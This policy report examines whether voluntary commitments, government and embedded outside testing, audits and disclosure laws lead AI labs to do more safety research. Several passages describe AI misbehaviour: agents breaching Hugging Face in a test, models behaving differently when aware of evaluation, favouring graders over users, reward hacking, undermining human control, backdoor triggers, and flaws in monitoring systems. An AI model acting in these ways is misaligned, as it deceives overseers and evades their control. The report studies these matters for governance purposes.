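The fullest check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models internally, and applies them to all 16 signatories. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

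The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
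| Testing by red teams | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting models from theft | 17% or 23% |

The two figures in the last row differ only because the paper gives Palantir 0% for this commitment in one part and 100% in another. Many companies earned full marks on labelling because they make no models that produce images or sound, so that score is too generous. Without the four labelling questions, the overall average falls to about 47%.

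The 55% for research combines four questions, two of which are about privacy and protecting children. On the question about safety research alone, 12 of the 16 companies scored a point, or 75%. The four that didn't were Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the point was easy to earn. A company needed only to show that it had produced research or tools for building safeguards and testing safety. Even Apple earned it. The question about "empowering" trust and safety teams was harder, because a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. These teams mostly deal with misuse of products, so we can learn little from this result about alignment researchers, but it is the closest the scoring comes to measuring how much support a lab gives its safety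 staff.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public documents are an imperfect guide to what companies did. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to disclose security work in particular. Some scores may also be too high, because the scorers gave credit for helpful steps even where a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere.

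The larger problem is that the scoring has no baseline, so it can't show whether the promises led to additional research. The researchers supplemented their own search with an automated one that covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. A lab could therefore have earned the research point with work it finished before making the promise. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and the paper suggests that the earlier signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the White House partly picked companies that were already doing what it asked. The paper recommends that companies report regularly on what they do to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether a promise changed anything.

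In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their promises, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had invested in safety research, testing and labelling, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information. Her findings also don't show whether the promises led to the safety research, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing some before the White House asked.

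### Bletchley and Seoul

Before the UK held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. It also issued a guide to what these policies might cover, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). One of the guide's nine headings was "Prioritising research on risks posed by AI".

The request clearly led companies to publish documents about their policies. Microsoft and Meta each released one whose title says it was prepared for the summit. But a company can answer a question about its research by listing its existing projects. The governments at the summit also signed a declaration calling for "increased transparency" from companies. It mentions "scientific research" alongside public-sector capability, so the research reads more like a task for governments.

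At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems", which is almost the wording of the White House commitment. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time, but the research promise had no deadline and no comparable way for outsiders to check it.

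Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them were among the sixteen that signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, were among four companies that signed later. By this count, the other six Seoul signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had not published a framework.

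Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, the first in September 2023. The other seven companies published theirs after signing, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The promise probably caused at least some companies to publish a framework, or to publish it sooner.

A framework can also create a need for research, because someone has to invent the promised tests and protections if they don't exist yet. Magic, a small company building coding models, promised to develop detailed tests for four dangers before it released a frontier model. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, wrote that it needed to develop new measures for AI tools that design biological molecules. But METR compared what the policies contain, not whether the companies did the work, and a company can often meet its framework with tests that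 others have already designed.

### How Anthropic's promises weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would warn when a model was approaching ASL-4. This was one of the few promises from any lab that required research, because Anthropic would have had to design tests for dangers that no model yet posed.

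In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model could help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published the warning tests for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked, noting that the board has to approve changes after consulting a trust meant to keep the company accountable. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website but left it out of its main list of revisions.

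The same release is also some of the better evidence that promises can work. Anthropic had promised stronger protections for a model this capable, and it added them, including classifiers that screen for weapons-related content. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, and government pressure was at most one reason for the policy behind them. But a lab that has promised not to release a model without a safeguard has a commercial reason to develop the safeguard, because the release has to wait until it is ready.

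In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act.

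This reasoning is plausible and matches the models of races in which a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. It also means that the promise is weakest in a close race. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company predicted something similar in February 2024, telling Obsolete that voluntary measures work until companies get close to human-level AI and competition takes over.

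Anthropic replaced the old pledge with published roadmaps of its safety work and regular risk reports. A roadmap could do more for research than a threat to pause, because it can include specific projects and dates. But the company chooses the goals and can revise them, as it revised the earlier policy.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check that they work, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. As part of the internal controls, companies must "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text. Monitoring and auditing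 are safety operations and compliance. The quoted passages contain no promise to do research. The closest is an agreement to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The threat of legislation was also much weaker than in 2023. The signatories accepted only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

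Companies also had less reason to fear the consequences of not signing. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. The White House may not have asked them to sign this time, but if it did, refusing doesn't appear to have harmed them much.

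The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). That freedom matters a lot for claims about research, because the invented lab described earlier could honestly report anything from 2% to 25% of its budget as safety spending, depending on its definition. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) is more favourable and describes the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation.

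Some of the commitments have since become more specific. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that January date. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such timetable.

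The accord might still lead to research indirectly. If an auditor finds that a monitor misses certain kinds of deception, and nobody knows how to detect them, the company would have to do research to fix the problem. This depends on whether the auditor is willing to report the failure and the board is willing to act on it. The regular meetings on standards also carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

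### Investigations as pressure

An investigation puts more pressure on a company than a request does, because officials can often compel the company to hand over documents and answer questions. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 30 September, the day after the accord, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

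The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so in principle it could treat a broken public promise as deception, which would give voluntary promises some legal force. This would work best for precise promises, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date. A promise to advance safety research would be hard to enforce this way, because a lab could cite almost any paper as proof that it had kept its promise.

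Investigations could lead a lab to do more research if it expects investigators to ask what it knew about a danger and what it did to reduce it. They could also discourage research, because a study showing that a model deceives its users may become evidence against the company that commissioned it, and a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody record the findings. The public reports of the two inquiries include no examples of research that a lab started because of them. Even if a lab announced a new project now, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was an investigation or the accidents that led to it.

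### Do promises delay laws or prepare them?

Critics say that voluntary promises let companies avoid legislation. Companies often do sign partly to make a law less likely, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. The American record seems to support this criticism. The 2023 signatories intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, but President Trump later rescinded it. Three years after the first signing, Congress was still considering a general law, the FRONTIER Act. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concluded from the new accord that the country would stick with self-regulation.

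This doesn't show that the promises caused the delay. Trump had rejected pre-emptive regulation at the United Nations a week before the signing, according to MercoPress, so he would probably have resisted a law with or without an accord. Legislation is also slow. In July 2023, DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) predicted that binding rules would take time and suggested that the commitments might serve as a framework for them.

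There is better evidence for the second idea, that promises help to shape later laws. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much as companies had promised to do in Seoul. METR's side-by-side comparison shows clear similarities between company policies and passages from both that law and the European Union's code of practice. Crowell & Moring says that the FRONTIER Act includes many of the principles in the 2026 accord, and that recent security breaches by AI agents helped to prompt the state laws. Promises may therefore have influenced what the laws say, even if the breaches did more to get them passed.

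Legislators could turn promises about frameworks and audits into legal duties because a regulator can check whether a framework or an auditor exists. The research promises of 2023 and 2024 were mostly too vague to become law in the same way. A government that wanted a future law to cover safety research would first need a more precise promise, such as a named project or an amount of computing, and a record of what research the lab was already doing when it signed.

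## Does outside access to models lead labs to do more safety research?

Outside testers have found flaws in AI models and their safeguards, and labs say they have fixed many of these flaws. Much of this repair work needs no new research. Access has also led to some research, but the clearest examples come from private agreements between labs and outside research groups, not from government testing.

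### How a test can lead to research

Suppose a government institute gets a new model eight weeks before release. Its testers ask the model for help making a dangerous virus and find that its filter misses requests disguised in a certain way. They report this to the lab privately, because publishing it would help others use the same trick, and include examples so the lab's engineers can reproduce the failure and find its cause. The engineers then change the filter, and the testers try again.

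A lab can go through all of this without doing any research. Suppose 50 of the testers' disguised requests got past the filter. The engineers could add those 50 to the filter's training data, and it would then block every one. If the testers sent the same 50 again, everyone would think the problem was solved. But if they wrote 50 new requests in the same disguise and 35 got through, the lab would know that the filter had learned the examples but not the disguise. It might then have to do research to invent a filter that copes with disguises nobody has tried yet.

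A lab's response also depends on when it hears about a flaw. Three days before a launch, it will probably block the reported examples and release the model. With eight weeks, it has time to look for the cause, though it may still prefer the quick fix.

The testers also learn more if they can switch the safeguards off. Besides measuring how well the whole product resists misuse, they can then see what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the model. A lab that learns its model is more dangerous without safeguards than it thought has a stronger reason to work on better ones.

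### What a government can offer

Labs can find outside testers without a government's help. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, before Britain or the United States had an AI institute. Government tests will add much only if they include something that private testers can't provide.

Governments know things about weapons that they can't publish. A lab's biologists can ask a model about a pathogen, but they may not know which technical problems have held back real weapons programmes. A government scientist with a security clearance may know, and can judge whether the model's answer would solve one of them. Secrecy rules may stop her from explaining her reasons to the lab, but she can tell it which kinds of answer to block.

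Labs also gain credibility from outside testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI described such testing as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Customers and politicians may trust a government tester's findings more than the company's own. This gives labs a reason to let outsiders test their models, but also to prefer tests they expect to pass.

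A public institute that works with several labs can also notice when one trick defeats all of their filters. It can then warn each lab separately, if its agreements allow it to share the finding.

### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the agreements let CAISI test models before release, continue to assess them afterwards and carry out "targeted research" with the companies. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards.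 CAISI can test in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement gives no specific terms for these revised agreements. For the new ones, it mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no deadline for handing over a model, and no duty to fix what CAISI finds or to delay a release. A lab could therefore give CAISI a model and not fix any of the flaws CAISI reports.

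UK AISI also tests models that companies choose to share with it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with both institutes, and that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and testing one early can reveal a problem while the lab still has time to change the training. Developers typically grant this kind of access through individual contracts and rarely make the terms visible to outsiders, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

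CAISI changed its name in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Repair or research?

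In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that the American and British institutes had found. OpenAI had closed security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic had fixed weaknesses in the classifiers that guard its models, in one case redesigning part of the system to deal with a whole type of attack.

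Most of this work was closing security holes, which makes a product safer but may teach the lab nothing it can use elsewhere. Anthropic's redesign comes closer to research, because the company presumably had to work out what a group of attacks had in common. The institutes seem to have made a real difference by finding these flaws, since the labs had missed them in their own testing. But both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in making the partnership look productive.

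Labs and testers can skip retesting more easily than any other step. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

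OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), provides better evidence of research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three results of their joint work. The two organisations tested how well OpenAI's training against scheming held up under pressure, and showed that a model behaves differently when it is aware of being evaluated. They also found that as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for.

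An outsider with only the public chatbot could hardly have made that last discovery, because it depends on comparing versions of a model from different stages of training. OpenAI had those versions and could have done the study alone. It may or may not have done so, but a partner that works almost entirely on this kind of research makes such a study more likely. Neither institute appears in Apollo's account of this work, so the study is evidence for outside access in general, not for government agreements.

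### METR's review of Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's review of Anthropic that autumn is the most detailed example of what someone with deep access can learn. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the review began earlier and was separate from the company's embedded evaluators, but that it showed why they were a good idea.

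METR worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it was, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than the protections against them. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

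METR then compared how quickly the scores had risen before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. In informal polls, staff who used the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

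The main estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Many of the tests had clear answers, unlike much real research. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Readers can't check most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR had kept the right to tell readers about redactions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but thought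 that publishing a roadmap for going faster would have been worse.

METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had seen a private version of the report and concluded that the public one understated how much Anthropic's AI development was accelerating.

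The review was itself safety research, because it produced an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic could have made. It is less clear whether the review led Anthropic to do more safety research. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed and take "new steps" on safety and security, but those steps could be operational work rather than research.

An earlier exchange suggests how criticism could lead to research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions, and that the argument overlooked a possible large acceleration of AI research. By the autumn, METR was inside the company measuring that acceleration with much better data. McCandlish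 says Anthropic started the process because it expected progress to speed up, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason, but METR did identify the missing research before anyone published it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups for its own programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for them on conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with staff and publication. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months. They are studying whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

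Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, has a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. If Transluce finds that a test misses deception, OpenAI will need a better test, which could require new research if there isn't one to copy.

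Critics say the assessors have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

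These limits matter for anyone trying to learn how much safety research a lab does. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew they were not getting the computing power the company had promised, but no one could have learned that by testing a model. An assessor would have had to hear it from the staff or see how the company allocated its chips. An employee is less likely to complain about a shortage if a company representative has to take part in the conversation.

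The government deserves little credit for this programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. But Altman had promised something stronger on 12 September, 17 days before the companies signed the accord. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

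### Safe harbours and audits

Most independent researchers have no agreement with a lab, so they have to test the public product. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could close her account or threaten to sue her. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith.

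Deciding who gets the protection is difficult, because a criminal looking for a way past a filter could also claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers offer safe harbours only to those who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", presumably so that anyone harmed by a careless tester can still seek compensation. Safe harbours cost a government very little and should bring labs more reports of flaws. But a researcher using the public product can't see inside the model or compare it with earlier versions, so labs may be able to deal with most of these reports through repairs rather than more research.

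In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with secure access to private information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims. They propose four levels of assurance and recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any significant way.

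Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so Brundage and colleagues want labs, governments and philanthropists to pay for research into the methods. Audits could most plausibly add research at these levels, because a government that wanted a level 3 audit would first need someone to develop the methods. An ordinary audit checks work the lab has already done and is mostly compliance. But it could help a government measure research if auditors could see how a lab allocates its computing, as Brundage and colleagues think they should. Auditors could then check a figure like the 6% of research computing that Anthropic says went to safety.

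Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess labs and could get more work if governments followed its advice. The paper does acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and it proposes a public body to supervise the auditors.

### Small models that resemble large ones

Researchers who want to study a model's inner workings need the model itself, which most labs won't release. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that governments require each lab to publish a small "analog" of every frontier model it releases. The analog would have a similar design to the large model but 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The lab would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model. It would have to release the analog within one to three months of the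 large model, under a licence that lets anyone study it.

They estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters, which would suit a frontier model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Teaching it to imitate the large one | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting it for three years | – | $1,813 |
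| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog would cost about 0.1% as much as training a frontier model, which is probably too low. They acknowledge that, with the same data, training costs should rise in proportion to a model's size. An analog would then cost 0.5% to 5% as much as the large model, or $5 million to $50 million for a lab that spent $1 billion on training. They reply that the lab can reuse the data and systems it built for the large model. That would save on preparation, but most of the cost in their table is chip time. Even $50 million would be affordable for a company as large as Anthropic.

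It is harder to know whether findings from a small model apply to a large one. The paper cites an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a model with half a billion parameters and a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They suppressed the behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activity, then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger had worked almost every time in those larger models, but it worked less than 5% of the time after the adjustment. Lee and colleagues transferred similar adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The paper puts the computing cost of these experiments at under $80, so a student could afford to do this kind of work.

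These results are encouraging, but a frontier model may be a hundred times larger than the largest of those models. Some of the behaviour that most worries safety researchers, such as noticing a test and acting differently, may barely appear in a small model. If findings do transfer well, attackers could practise on the analog and use what they learned against the large model. The proposal tries to prevent this by requiring a security check before release. Everyone who wrote the paper, including Oozeer, works at the AI company Martian, so it would be worth having someone else test the idea at a larger scale before a government requires it.

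Analogs would mostly add research outside the labs. A lab might adopt what outsiders discovered, but it would not have to do more safety research itself.

### When either side can walk away

A lab can stop sharing its models once a voluntary agreement ends, and it is most likely to want to stop when the results would embarrass it. Stopping would lose it some credibility and access to government expertise, which may be enough to keep it cooperating in normal times. In a close race, a lab might decide that a few weeks' head start was worth more than either.

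So far, though, the American government has been the less reliable partner. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. A small institute that keeps losing staff will struggle to check months later whether a lab's fix worked.

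In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill could make CAISI more stable, but labs could still refuse to share their models unless a law required it.

### Whether testers stay independent

Testers need labs to invite them back, which gives them a reason to be lenient. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it use their models for free, according to its *Featured Research*. Companies also influence what the public learns. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a lot of private information, then approved which private details METR could publish.

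METR's record doesn't suggest that this has made it timid. METR (2026) found in March that an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models generally presented the evidence clearly. Two months later METR rejected the reasoning in part of another Anthropic report, and in August Anthropic gave it access for 11 weeks. So a tester doesn't always lose access after criticizing a lab. But METR is well known, and a lab would attract attention by dropping it. A smaller group might be more cautious, and a lab can choose not to invite a group it expects to be harsh.

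Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to labs, and requiring people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Government testers don't depend on labs for money, but they face political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry.

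### Whether outside tests replace a lab's own

Suppose a lab has 20 people testing for dangerous capabilities, and a government institute assigns 10 of its own to the same tests. If the lab then moves 10 of its testers to product work, the public has paid for 10 testers but the total is still 20. OpenAI says outside evaluations supplement the ones it runs under its own safety framework. That describes how the company intends to use them, but it might still have hired more testers if outsiders had not been available.

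The risk is smaller when outsiders do something the lab can't, such as using classified knowledge of weapons to evaluate a model, than when they run routine tests that any competent team could run. A government could reduce the risk by concentrating on work that labs can't do and by asking labs to report how many testers they employ before and after an agreement.

Outside researchers are also scarce. If Apollo's six people would otherwise have spent those four months studying scheming elsewhere, the pilot adds less research than it seems to.

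## What do disclosure laws make labs do?

Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI labs to publish their safety methods. Unlike voluntary tests, these laws are binding. Labs have published fuller safety frameworks as the laws approached or took effect, and some must now give officials information that companies used to keep private. None of the laws sets a minimum amount of safety research, and there is little evidence so far that they have led labs to do more of it.

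### How a duty to publish could lead to research

Suppose a law requires a lab to explain how it would notice if a model switched off the software that monitors it, and the staff drafting the answer realise that the lab has no reliable test for this. The lab could spend $20 million developing one. It could also write that it "takes a range of measures to maintain oversight", which costs almost nothing and is probably true, or falsely claim to have a test.

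Publication puts some pressure on the lab to do the research. Outside experts can compare a vague answer with a rival's specific one, and customers, journalists and the lab's own staff may ask about the difference. The law can also punish false claims. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If officials had a one in two chance of discovering a lie, the lab would expect to pay $500,000, far less than the research would cost, so it would need another reason to be honest, such as the fear of losing customers. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A lab with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, or $150 million on average at the same odds, which is much more than the research would cost.

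A fine for lying, however large, won't push a lab to do more safety research if the lab can legally publish a vague statement instead. A disclosure law has to require detail as well as honesty. If a lab had to name its test and report how often the test fails, it would have to develop one or publicly admit that it had none.

Detailed disclosures also help researchers outside the lab. A university group that can read how a lab tests for sabotage may find a flaw in the method or design a better one, even if the lab itself does nothing more.

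### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all target developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act covers AI in general, and a Code of Practice details how developers of the most capable models can comply with it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

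| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; more duties above $500m in yearly revenue | Developers of models above the same training threshold | As California | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and offered in the EU, unless exempted |
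| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | As California, in more detail | Publish it and review it yearly | Write it, follow it and publish at least a summary |
| Model reports | Publish by the release of a new or substantially changed model | As California | As California | Send to the EU's AI Office before release |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
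| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | As California | None among its main duties | Security duties apply before release |
| Audits | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it uses outside assessors | As California | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluation of new models, unless similar to ones already judged safe |
| Penalties | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | The attorney general can sue | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
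| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for false statements; January 2028 for most duties | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

Much of the detail on California and the EU comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for lab staff. The guide describes New York's law as very similar to California's apart from its faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks, so the New York column uses "as California". The summary of the main Illinois duties comes from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

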